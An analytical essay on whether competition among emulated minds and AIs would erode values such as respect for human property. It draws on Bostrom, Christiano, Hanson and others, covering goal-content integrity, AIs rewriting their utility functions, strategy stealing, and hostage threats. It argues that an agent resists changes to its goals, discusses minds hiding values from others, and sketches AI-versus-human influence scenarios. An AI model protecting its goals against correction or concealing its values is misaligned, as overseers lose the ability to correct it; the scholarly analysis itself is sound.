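In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goals, called terminal values in this report, from change. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises as it learns more.

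The agent has to judge the change by the values it already has. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only to make paperclips and begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has to ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be to keep the paperclip goal. Similarly, an em whose final goal is that retirees keep their savings will ask whether retirees would keep more of their savings if she stopped caring, and normally they wouldn't.

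Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival for software minds. Humans usually care about their own survival for its own sake, but an agent that can switch bodies and duplicate itself may not need any particular copy to last, as long as some copy with its goals does.

The argument doesn't hold for every kind of mind. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. An agent's utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and scores the future by its current utility function. An agent that instead asks how satisfied it will be afterwards has a reason to choose values that are easy to satisfy. An em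 tired of feeling guilty might remove her guilt for that reason, without thinking much about what she would do without it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest after the first unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that point she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent one.

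The critic seems right about anyone who plans ahead. But the erosion argument requires only that some minds edit their own values, rationally or not. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, and sometimes we change them knowingly. For example, people who don't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love it for its own sake.

### When editing serves the old values

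Even an agent that protects its goals may have good reason to change them. Bostrom gives four kinds of case. The agent may want to reassure others who can see its goals, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal so that they will trade with it. It may want to satisfy or frustrate others' wishes about what its goals should be. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Lastly, it may drop part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than the small chance of it ever affecting a decision justifies.

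An em who never deals with humans could delete her scruples about them to save storage. That seems a weak reason, since a scruple presumably takes up little of an emulated brain. Reassuring others is a stronger reason for an em to edit her values. According to the paper with the paperclip machine, final goals rarely or never change except in certain game-theoretic situations, but in a crowded em economy those situations could come up every working day.

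Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI should rewrite its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve the old one better. It will usually expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what it wants.

They argue that an AI may achieve more of what it currently wants by changing its goals. It could adopt any useful behaviour without changing them, but others may respond to the goals themselves. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. Good behaviour won't satisfy him, because he can see that your values haven't changed.

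Cooperation can produce the same result without threats. Suppose AIs meet in random pairs each day, and a pair can reliably cooperate only if each AI can see from the other's utility function that the other intends to cooperate. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing others this way, with the rest going to its original goals. An AI with a higher p gets more resources. If Bill devotes 50 per cent of his utility function to not betraying friends and Cindy devotes 51 per cent, you would prefer Cindy as an ally, other things being equal. Bill can respond by going to 52 per cent, and so on. Miller and colleagues conclude that p approaches one when many AIs are struggling to survive.

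The paper lists four conditions for this "hyper-competitive" result: many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, everyone has the same technology, and the AIs don't coordinate to limit competition. Ems who earn 1 per cent more than their rent could meet all four. Ems with a comfortable margin wouldn't meet the second, and a group that agreed on a maximum for p wouldn't meet the fourth. Such an agreement would be easier to police if everyone could see everyone else's values, but an AI might still cheat by making an edit that only one partner could observe.

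Miller and colleagues warn that an AI could lose its original goals in stages, even if each edit to its values looks like an improvement when the AI makes it. An AI that wants only paperclips should agree to value them less only if it expects more paperclips as a result, so the original goal may never disappear completely. But the AI might form an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, in which both agree to value the two products equally. If they then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values, giving in may be worth it under their new, shared values because it would produce more thumbtacks. The AI that once cared only about paperclips would then want to get rid of them.

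To prevent this, the AI could add a clause when it first edits itself, forbidding later edits that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack AI may be reluctant to trust a partner that is still protecting its old goal.

Even the strongest competition might not make all AIs alike. If aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but badly against each other, both types can persist. Allies may also adopt some of each other's goals, so that a goal losing weight in one mind gains some in another.

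The trait that spreads in this model is reliability toward partners, which is more pleasant than greed. Self-editing could make it hard to remain an ordinary, slightly unreliable person. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that visibly compels you to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it before a first date, anyone who didn't would look suspicious. But ems don't work with an idle owner day to day, so those who edit themselves to attract partners have little reason to make themselves respect her savings unless their partners care how they treat her.

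### Which values self-editing removes

Suppose two ems, Ruth and Clara, both think it is wrong in itself to take retirees' savings. Honesty costs each of them 1 per cent of her income, and neither has any income to spare. Ruth cares about honesty but cares more about her lineage's survival, while Clara would rather her lineage die out than live by theft.

Someone offers to remove the scruple from both Ruth and Clara. Ruth accepts. She values the scruple for its own sake, but by her own ranking she gains more than she loses. Goal-content integrity doesn't stop her, because the edit protects the goal she ranks highest. Clara refuses for the same kind of reason, since the edited Clara would do what she most wants not to do. Her lineage then loses ground at 1 per cent per generation, as it would if self-editing were impossible.

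So self-editing removes a value when the mind ranks it below whatever removing it would serve. Ordinary selection then acts on the highest-ranked values, which remain. Suppose 99 per cent of ems are honest at the start, but nine in ten of them rank honesty as Ruth does. If those ems all edit out their honesty in the first generation, the honest share of the population drops at once to about 10 per cent, then to 1 per cent after about 240 more generations. Without self-editing, the fall from 99 to 1 per cent takes 914 generations. With daily generations, self-editing shortens the decline from two and a half years to eight months.

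Editing makes a bigger difference when everyone starts out honest. If copying were perfect and every em were like Clara, ems would stay honest forever, however much it hurt them in competition, but a single em like Ruth is enough to create the first dishonest lineage.

Ruth's choice also depends on her income. If she earned 50 per cent more than her rent and factories kept adding computers, she could keep her scruple and still leave more descendants every generation. She would then delete it only if she cared about her lineage's share of the population, or if she expected harder times. An em who cares most about growth will immediately delete any scruple if doing so brings in a little extra income.

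It also matters whether the value is a goal or a rule. Clara follows a rule against stealing, and even a small theft would break it. If her goal were instead to minimize theft in the world, she might reason that her lineage is shrinking and that much worse thieves will take its place. A slightly dishonest lineage that held its ground could mean less theft overall, so she might edit out her own refusal to steal in order to prevent theft. This resembles the paperclip AI that puts less weight on paperclips in order to get more of them. Competition can lead minds to compromise on a goal while leaving a rule intact, at least until the lineage that follows the rule has dwindled away.

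Nobody knows how most ems would rank respect for property. Many decent people would steal to save their starving child, which suggests they rank respect for property below their children's survival. An em facing deletion might feel much the same about her copies. If so, ems like Ruth are probably the more common type, and much of ems' respect for property could disappear soon after they became able to edit it out.

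### Minds that return to a costly value

Values can change in both directions. Some dishonest ems might become honest because a friend persuades them, a botched tweak happens to have that effect, or an overseer reverses an earlier edit. Bostrom says that if agents sometimes lose the values that make life worthwhile, at least as large a flow in the other direction must offset the loss. When a value also puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage, that flow must also replace the holders that selection removes.

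Let v be the fraction of non-holders who take up the costly value in each generation. When holders are rare, nearly everyone is a non-holder, so these converts add about v to the holders' share of the population. Selection meanwhile removes about s times the share they already have. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

s × share = v, so share = v/s

Population geneticists use the same reasoning to estimate how common a harmful mutation will be. If one in a million ems without the value acquires it each generation, and those with it leave 1 per cent fewer copies, the long-run share is 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand. In a population of a billion ems, 100,000 would have the value at any time. The value would persist, but it would be too rare to make much difference to a human with savings.

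This assumes that the value's share shrinks only because its holders multiply more slowly. If drift or editing also removed the value from 1 per cent of holders each generation, the share would be about half as large. A safety pact could reduce that loss, but it wouldn't raise the share above v/s, because ems who kept the value would still multiply more slowly.

The formula also gives the conversion rate needed to keep a costly value common. If ems that respect property made 1 per cent fewer copies per generation, one non-holder in two hundred would have to convert each generation for half of all ems to hold the value. If the conversion rate v were as large as the disadvantage s, the value would eventually spread to everyone.

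Such high rates seem unlikely without outside pressure, because goal-content integrity also protects values that don't slow growth. An em who wants only to grow will turn down a new scruple that slows her growth by 1 per cent. Ruth might try to get around this by hiding a program in her own mind that restores her honesty once her lineage is safe. But Miller and colleagues expect AIs to search themselves for such programs, since the edited mind no longer wants its old values back. Scruples would then arise mostly by accident, and an accident that installs a scruple about other people's savings is probably much rarer than one that removes it.

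## Values that cost nothing until they are acted on

An em who wants retirees to be comfortable doesn't have to spend anything on them today. She can work as hard as her greediest rival, put every spare dollar into copies and computers, and help the retirees later, when her lineage owns far more. Until then, her budget looks the same as that of an em who wants only to grow. Selection works against lineages that spend on things other than growth, so it won't work against hers until she starts spending on the retirees.

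An em can keep a terminal value now and act on it later. This is probably the best general reply to the erosion argument, because it works for any terminal value that can wait. If goal-content integrity holds, the em has a reason to keep the value, and competition gives her a reason to delay acting on it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Writers on AI call this strategy stealing, a name from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere, pretend to be going second, and follow that strategy. If it ever required a square she had already marked, she could mark any empty square instead. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

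Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to a contest between humans and AI systems that don't share human goals. He assumes that whatever such an AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning the humans can decide later what to use it for.

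Suppose the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and copy its methods. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but thinks it is close enough to serve as a default. Most of his essay describes eleven ways it could fail.

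The argument carries over to ems if we replace the AI with a lineage that wants only growth. A lineage that is fond of retirees can learn the same trades, rent the same computers, buy the same shares and keep the profits. Some methods are harder to copy. For example, a lineage might do business mainly with others that share its values, which works better the more of them there are. But this favors common values, so it would help respect for property as long as most ems had it.

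The same reply applies to humans who can't work, since an idle owner can hire ems to invest for her. She doesn't need any skills, but the ems she hires have to give her the money back.

### Spending now and spending later

Two lineages each start with $1 million and earn 10 per cent a period. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a twentieth of its return on gardens for retirees, so its wealth grows by 9.5 per cent a period. Each period, its wealth as a fraction of the first lineage's is multiplied by 1.095 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.99545. That fraction halves in ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.99545, or about 152 periods. By then the first lineage has about $1.96 trillion and the second about $979 billion.

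A third lineage likes gardens just as much but postpones them. After 152 periods it has $1.96 trillion, the same as the first. It can now spend $979 billion on gardens and still be as rich as the second lineage, which has spent only about $52 billion on them in that time. The selection cost, s, is about 0.45 per cent for the second lineage and zero for the third, because selection acts on spending on gardens and not on wanting them.

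The retirees might not have to wait long. If the em economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, a 10 per cent gain takes about four days, so 152 periods take about 21 months.

A value that needs only a fixed sum each period is also fairly safe for a lineage with capital. If the second lineage spent $40,000 a period on gardens and never raised the budget, its wealth would start to fall behind, but the budget would soon be trivial next to its income. In the long run, its wealth would level off at 60 per cent of the first lineage's. A lineage keeps losing ground for ever when its spending grows in step with its wealth. Ems without savings don't benefit from a fixed budget, because the sum would come out of the few dollars they have left after rent.

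In an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano used this kind of reasoning to predict that altruistic values would have more influence in the future. Evolution gave animals direct desires for food and offspring because animals rarely plan far ahead. An agent that does plan can want almost anything and still see that it should gather resources first. He argued that selection favours patience among planners that can also copy themselves accurately.

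But waiting suits some values better than others. An em who wants a better world in ten thousand years can wait, but one who wants to rest this Sunday can't, because someone else's rest in ten thousand years is no substitute. Strategy stealing therefore does little to preserve the leisure and play that Bostrom feared losing, unless ems want these things for their descendants and don't mind going without them. Christiano accepted that preferences about one's own near future would eventually lose most of their influence.

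### What economists found about survival

Economists have studied a similar question about investors. According to an old hypothesis, markets favour traders with accurate beliefs because other traders lose money to them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, investigated this with a model in which traders differ in their beliefs, discount factors and payoff functions. Beliefs are the probabilities traders give to future events. Discount factors measure patience, so a trader with a factor of 0.98 values satisfaction one period from now at 98 per cent of the same satisfaction today. Payoff functions determine how much satisfaction traders get from each level of consumption.

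Blume and Easley proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, only discount factors and beliefs determine whether a trader survives. Their result covers economies with complete markets, where people can trade a contract for every possible future event, because equilibria in those economies are Pareto optimal.

A case with two traders shows why patience matters so much. If both have accurate beliefs and logarithmic payoff functions, an extra dollar is worth 1/c to a trader who consumes c. Let β₁ and β₂ be their discount factors. In an efficient allocation, the traders have no further swap across time that would please them both, and this requires that

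c₂/c₁ = constant × (β₂/β₁)^t

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the less patient trader's consumption relative to the other's halves about every 68 periods. The odds formula applies here too, with impatience as the selective disadvantage. Other payoff functions change the path, but as long as total output stays within fixed limits, the less patient trader's consumption still goes to zero.

The payoff function is the closest thing in this model to what an agent enjoys, so the result supports strategy stealing. An em who will eventually use her wealth for retirees can survive as well as one who will use it for monuments to herself, provided they are equally patient and well informed. But a small difference in patience is enough to make a trader vanish. A lineage that wants only growth behaves much like a trader with a discount factor very close to one, and anyone who cares about the future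 even slightly less will eventually lose to it.

A patient lineage can also fail because of its beliefs. Ems whose fondness for retirees leads them to overrate the companies retirees own will lose money to ems who value those companies accurately. All else equal, the market selects for traders who learn by Bayes' rule and initially give some weight to the truth. Among those traders, it favors the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate. This last effect is slow. With logarithmic payoffs, one extra unknown lowers a trader's relative consumption by roughly a factor of ten between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth period.

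When markets are incomplete, these conclusions can fail and payoff functions can matter for survival. For example, if nobody sells insurance against theft, a trader who dreads poverty may save more than a calmer rival and become richer, even if the rival is just as patient and forecasts better. An em economy's markets would probably be incomplete in the way that matters here, because no insurer could credibly promise to pay out if property law collapsed, when the promise itself would depend on that law. Blume and Easley later showed that the conditions they had found necessary for survival aren't sufficient, so even a lineage as patient and accurate as any rival has no guarantee of surviving.

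*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) examines which preferences survive when population depends on economic conditions. In its equilibrium, the population is as large as the environment can sustain, and all agents have the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow. The survivors act as if maximising the sum of well-being per person over present and future generations, without discounting later ones, so no parents remain who put their own comfort ahead of their great-grandchildren's.

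*Natural selection and saving*, a summary of the paper on Jason Collins's blog, explains that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for work and saving, with fewer people and more capital per person. A crowded em economy might therefore produce different habits from one still spreading into empty territory.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, recommended Hansson and Stuart's paper to readers who wondered whether their descendants would want the same things they do. In the paper, every agent ends up with the fittest preferences. This conflicts with Christiano less than it first appears to, because Hansson and Stuart describe survivors by how they act, and a lineage that is saving up for gardens acts just as they predict. The result becomes a problem for that lineage only once it starts to buy gardens.

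*On Evolved Values*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless a strong, civilisation-wide government stops evolution. Patient altruists would behave like those descendants until they acted on their values, so nobody could tell by watching the survivors work whether they mainly wanted to reproduce or to help others later.

### When it would be safe to spend

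The lineage that waited 152 periods still loses ground once it starts spending. If it spends a twentieth of its return every period, its relative wealth halves over the next 152 periods. Waiting helps only if falling behind eventually stops doing harm.

There may come a time when a lineage can safely act on such values. Once every reachable resource has a secure owner, a lineage can spend part of its share on gardens without losing the rest to faster growers. Physical limits might also help, since waiting no longer makes anyone richer once growth ends. But if strong lineages can still take things from weak ones, the end of growth makes spending more dangerous, because lineages can then expand only by taking from others.

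Without a safe time, a patient lineage may never spend. At a 10 per cent return, it can always buy 10 per cent more gardens by waiting one more period. If it cares only about the total number of gardens, not when they appear, it has the same reason to wait in period 1,000 as in period one. If it waits for ever, the retirees never get any gardens and are no better off than if the lineage had never cared about them.

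The risk of losing everything makes waiting less attractive, but the risk has to be large before spending now is better. At a 10 per cent return, a lineage that wants as many gardens as possible on average should keep waiting unless its risk of ruin is above about 9 per cent a period. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a period, it has only a 22 per cent chance of lasting 152 periods. So it could make the best choice every time, by its own standards, and still probably end with nothing. A sensible lineage might therefore plant a few gardens early as insurance, and accept a small disadvantage under selection.

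Some values also require using resources regularly, however high the return on investing them instead. A retiree who lives off her investments has to buy food this month, even if leaving the money invested would give her a trillion dollars in 21 months, because she would starve before then. Similarly, an em who values her friends can delay paying for a monument to them, but she may lose them if she ignores them for a thousand years of her own experience.

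### Rivals that never stop growing

A lineage that loves gardens and one that loves paperclips both want resources as a means to something else. If they are racing to claim land and wasting half of it in the process, both would prefer to slow down and have more left over, though they may not trust each other enough to agree to it.

Some writers on the far future worry more about "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust has no reason to accept a deal to waste less, because it wants to use things up. The gardeners could keep pace by stripping the soil too, but they would then have nowhere to plant anything. If stripping the soil raises returns from 10 to 10.1 per cent per period, gardeners who refuse to do it will see their wealth relative to the locusts' halve about every 763 periods.

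How much this matters depends on whether a lineage can defend what it already has. If defending is easier than attacking, slower lineages keep their territory and lose only the race for unclaimed resources, which may be tolerable. They have to build weapons if attacking is easier, and they can't negotiate arms limits with an opponent that enjoys building weapons. Some people who have thought about war between distant star systems expect defenders to have the advantage because attackers must send so much material so far. That seems plausible, but nobody has much evidence.

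The locust is also a rival invented to have an advantage. We could invent such a rival for almost any set of values, but that doesn't mean anyone will build one. Still, the em economy might produce minds at least partly like locusts without anyone designing them. A few of the first people scanned may already value growth for its own sake. Others may at first want growth so they can have gardens, then forget about the gardens after centuries of subjective time spent only on growth.

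### Hostages

Caring about something also gives others a way to threaten you. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 per cent of agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The large group can't copy this strategy, because most of what it threatened to destroy would be its own. Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the players are dividing a fixed total.

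An em lineage that cares about retirees could face a smaller version of the same threat. A rival might threaten to poison the retirees' town unless the lineage hands over a tenth of its computers. A lineage that doesn't care about humans would ignore the threat. One that does care might do better to commit to never giving in, but it has to be willing to lose the town if the rival doesn't believe the commitment.

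A lineage could also hide its concern until it is ready to spend resources on it. Blackmailers can't exploit a value they don't know about, and secrecy fits the plan of behaving exactly like a growth-seeker. But the deals that Miller and colleagues describe depend on openness, and a lineage that hides one value may have trouble proving that it isn't hiding others.

Humans who rely on digital minds to act for them are more exposed. Christiano points out that if an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular human wants, her rivals can damage that goal by killing her or changing her mind. Living in isolation could protect her from plagues, and rarely talking to anyone could protect her from manipulation, but few people would accept that life. He also considers putting people into storage and reviving them later, which he thinks would work but would make most people very unhappy. An em who cares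 about retirees for her own reasons doesn't need a living human to tell her what to do, though she still has to protect the retirees.

Agents that don't mind whether the world survives can also take profitable risks that others won't. Christiano doesn't consider this a big problem at present, because extinction would be much easier to cause deliberately than accidentally through recklessness. He is less sure about bargaining and threats, which he could imagine being very important.

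Simple values may also have an advantage because agents can combine them easily, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs did. Lineages that haven't yet decided what they want can't specify a compromise as easily. Christiano suggests that they could divide what they produce together, vote on how to use it, or hold a lottery for control of it. These options seem workable if the lineages roughly trust each other, and less so otherwise.

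### Keeping a value for a thousand generations

Waiting works only if the descendants who eventually have the money still want to spend it on gardens. A lineage must check its copies for changes in their values and turn down some enhancements that might cause such changes. A rival that is happy for any descendant to become powerful, whatever it wants, avoids this work.

If the checks reduce growth by 0.1 per cent each generation, the careful lineage's relative wealth halves in about 693 generations. Distraction could cause the same loss. An em who spends 36 seconds of a ten-hour working day thinking wistfully about gardens loses 0.1 per cent of her working time, though a little longing might also make her work harder.

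Careful lineages might also expand less, because they may hesitate to send copies to another continent or another star if they can't be sure those copies will stay loyal. Countries have often founded colonies that later broke away, and some became very powerful. A country that wanted only influential offshoots would count that as a success, but one that wanted its own way of life to continue might regret founding the colonies.

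Very loose values can also hold a lineage back, because its descendants soon want many different things, some of which slow growth. A lineage that copies itself more faithfully has more descendants like itself. Competition may therefore favour lineages that preserve their values fairly well but not perfectly, and that take less care to do so where there is unclaimed territory than where everything already has an owner.

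The optimistic answer is that once a lineage has learned how to build successors that share its values, it can reuse the same methods and spend only a tiny fraction of its resources on double-checking. A one-off cost of 10 per cent of its wealth leaves it with 90 per cent of its rival's wealth from then on. Even a careful check uses far fewer resources than the lineage would lose if a disloyal successor turned on it.

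Checking the values of new minds may never get easier, because each new type may be as hard for its makers to understand as the previous one was. This seems less likely to be a problem for plain ems, since checking a copy against its original takes no new theory of minds. Ems that keep redesigning themselves to stay competitive are in a worse position, because they may already have lost the values they want to check.

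### Waiting and refraining

These objections make strategy stealing less reliable, but it still has many uses. A lineage that wants rich future retirees, a museum of human history, or many happy minds in the far future can gather resources first without compromising that goal. At worst, it may have to wait a long time and spend some of its resources on security. Respect for property can't be postponed in this way, because it limits how a lineage may gather resources.

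Christiano comes close to this point in the last of his eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. People spend some of their resources on things other than influence over the distant future, because they care about other things too. If humans own 99 per cent of the world and invest a tenth of that in future influence, while an AI with 1 per cent invests everything, the AI gets about 10 per cent of the influence. He treats this as a one-time disadvantage, which a majority could perhaps reduce by taxing savers. But people may also care how they get their resources, and an agent without such scruples could outcompete them. Christiano says that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doubts that this will matter much in practice, though he isn't confident.

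Hanson is fairly relaxed because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering and defending resources. That may be true of wanting a nice house, but it is less obviously true of leaving alone a large fortune whose owner can't defend it. In his scenario, humans begin with most of the wealth.

Clara, the em who would rather her lineage die out than live by theft, can't use the gardeners' plan. Her value is a rule against taking things rather than something she has to buy, so she can't put it off. If she empties a retiree's account this year and resolves to respect property from next year, she has already broken her rule.

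Nora, another em, has no such rule but wants retirees to be as rich as possible in the long run. She might take $1 million from a retiree now, invest it at 10 per cent, and have $117 million after fifty periods. She could then give back a hundred times what she took and keep the rest. By her own standards she may have done well, at least if the retiree has survived and would have earned less by investing the money herself. Nora competes on equal terms with thieves because she steals too, and if she loses her fortune or changes her mind before she repays the retiree, the retiree gets nothing.

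So a digital mind's lasting concern for humans doesn't guarantee that it will leave their property alone. Nora's concern might survive fierce competition for a very long time because it doesn't affect what she does now. Clara's rule protects the retiree from the first day, but she loses out every time she passes up a profitable theft. A promise to obey the rule later wouldn't help the retiree, who might have nothing left by then. Clara can keep her rule without falling behind her competitors only if theft is unprofitable, whether because locks are too good, courts act too quickly, or other ems are too unwilling to deal with a thief.

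## Does competition keep useful human traits?

Clara's refusal to steal may also help her compete. If the habit that keeps her from robbing retirees also makes her careful with her clients' accounts, employers may want more copies of her. Hanson thinks much of human character is useful in this way, and that employers would therefore adapt it to new purposes instead of removing it. In 2016, the year *The Age of Em* came out, he argued about this with two readers who expected ems to become much less human than he did.

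### Editing ems until they only work

In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts much of the economics but doubts that em workers would stay recognisably human for long. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sex drive, since sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expects employers to go much further.

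Stimulants such as Adderall keep people focused on a task, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. But an em has no body to damage, and engineers could apply the effect to one part of her brain and reload a saved copy if anything went wrong. If an em who drafts contracts started thinking about philosophy at work, her employer could raise the dose. He might also take control of her brain's reward centres ("wireheading") so that she wanted only to finish the contract.

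Alexander thinks this leads towards an economy with no purpose outside itself, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. At first the battery's inventor wants to improve the world, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then software replaces the inventor and the executive, banks run by software replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories. Each change makes the firm more efficient, but together they remove every person whose goals the firm served.

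Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrates how useful human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects its task but may notice a problem or opportunity nobody was looking for. People who build friendships and follow office politics often do better than those who just get on with the work, and love and sex can help hold such relationships together. Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long essays on many topics. Drugs that stopped him daydreaming probably wouldn't make him much more productive.

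Hanson also argues that the parts of the mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so engineers should usually do better to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them than to start from scratch.

In a passage that Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6 per cent, and six minutes of rest restore it. But copying gives employers another way to get a fresh worker. In one of Alexander's examples, a surgeon em gets one good night's sleep, and her employer saves a copy of her in the morning. When she gets tired, the employer lets her finish the operation, deletes her and starts the saved copy. She never has to sleep again, even though nobody has edited her mind. This works only if she doesn't need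 to remember anything from one shift to the next, so an em running a long research project would still need breaks.

Hanson's evidence comes from people whose minds nobody could edit, and he limits his claim to the early em era. A commenter on his post pointed out that any firm would switch to an em who did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power, and that the researchers who made the change could charge a fee for every copy. The prospect of such fees would probably lead researchers to find many similar savings, which together might remove most of the human traits Hanson expects employers to keep.

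### Choosing docile people from the start

Caplan thought employers would hardly need to edit anyone. On Econlib, he asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. In a later post, Caplan gave the argument in five steps:

1. Most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't either.
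2. Humans will choose which brains to copy and what situations the copies wake up in, and self-interest will guide them.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know what each worker can do, so they punish people for failing at things they couldn't have done.
4. Copying solves that problem. An owner can run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others.
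5. Human control will last, because owners will breed ems for docility, as farmers do with animals, and docile ems are unlikely to revolt.

Caplan doesn't think ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe. In another Econlib post (2016), he wrote that he expects people to treat ems about as they treat video game characters.

Hanson disputed most of this. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect their copies to be treated as human, or someone kills them against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the research, he writes that slaves made up only about 10 per cent of the Roman Empire. Owners used close control and threats of pain for jobs like rowing galleys and picking cotton. For complex jobs, they more often let slaves decide the details and keep some of the income, because such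 work depends on motivation.

On Econlib, Caplan gave the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. We can't tell from one success how many other projects fear has ruined, but the case does suggest that people can do difficult intellectual work under threat.

The evidence on docility is limited. Hanson found that personality researchers treat it as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. He found no data on what slave buyers paid for docility, but he found that buyers in the American South preferred slaves who came with a guarantee that they wouldn't run away, which suggests they valued something close to docility.

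Employers could copy one exceptional person who is both docile and brilliant, so we can't tell from averages whether competition would keep useful human traits. Hanson grants that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

Insisting on docility would still mean hiring less productive workers, because it leaves fewer people to choose from. If one person in a thousand is docile enough, and docility is unrelated to talent, the employer gets the best of 10 million people instead of the best of 10 billion. Under the assumptions behind Hanson's estimate of the best clan's lead, that worker is about a fifth less productive. If one person in ten is docile enough, the loss is about 7 per cent. Docility would have to save at least that much in supervision or wages to be worth it.

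Slavery might not pay either when wages are so low. A commenter on Hanson's review observed that if an em earns only 0.1 per cent above subsistence, a monitor that costs 0.1 per cent as much to run as she does uses up the whole surplus.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says he and Caplan agree that competition selects for the most productive combination of people, mental tweaks, training and work habits. He thinks the best evidence about such workers is therefore the most productive people alive today, who aren't at all robot-like. That seems right for the first ems, but the evidence is weaker for later ones, because today's most productive people can quit their jobs and nobody can adjust their brains.

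### Obedient workers and honest ones

An em of the kind Alexander expects would be too absorbed in drafting a contract to think of robbing a retiree, but she would be just as absorbed if the contract were meant to cheat him out of his house. The retiree's safety would depend on whoever controlled her reward centres, and a firm run by profit-seeking software might have no scruples. Alexander nevertheless accepts Hanson's reasons for thinking that ordinary humans could live on their investments for a while, perhaps in enclaves like those of the Amish. This is hard to reconcile with the story of the battery firm, in which human shareholders disappear.

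Caplan thinks docile ems wouldn't rob their human masters, so he sees little threat to human property from ems. But docile ems would also obey a dishonest master, so a retiree might still have a good deal to fear from a neighbour who owned a million of them.

Hanson's ems keep their initiative, their eye for opportunities and their talent for office politics, all of which would help them organise a raid on human savings. They would also keep the human habit of obeying the law, but Hanson relies mainly on their need for the same legal system that protects humans. He calls this "a reasonable hope", which he says is quite different from telling people not to worry. After Hanson and Caplan debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30 per cent.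 He evidently thinks ems could stay recognisably human and still be dangerous.

### Four billion years of competition

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson wrote that he wasn't surprised when non-economists were terrified of future competition, but he hadn't expected it from Caplan, a libertarian economist. He thought both Caplan and Alexander believed that competition tends to turn life into hell unless something like strong moral feeling prevents it.

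Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes his fear that competition will eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value just to exist. Hanson answered this more fully in *Earth: A Status Report*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He replies that life on Earth has been competing for about four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion. He judges that the lives of those animals, and of the hundred billion humans so far, have on average been worth living. On this view, competition has not come close to destroying all value in that time.

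Hanson expects values to change. For example, our descendants might get so used to communicating by text that they stop talking aloud, and most might then lose interest in music. He doesn't think this would be terrible. He suspects that Alexander wants to preserve values broader than a taste for one style of music but narrower than a wish to reproduce, and he doesn't see why everyone else should care so much about values at that level. He also repeats his prediction that our descendants will come to value reproduction directly, and says their values will then never need to change again.

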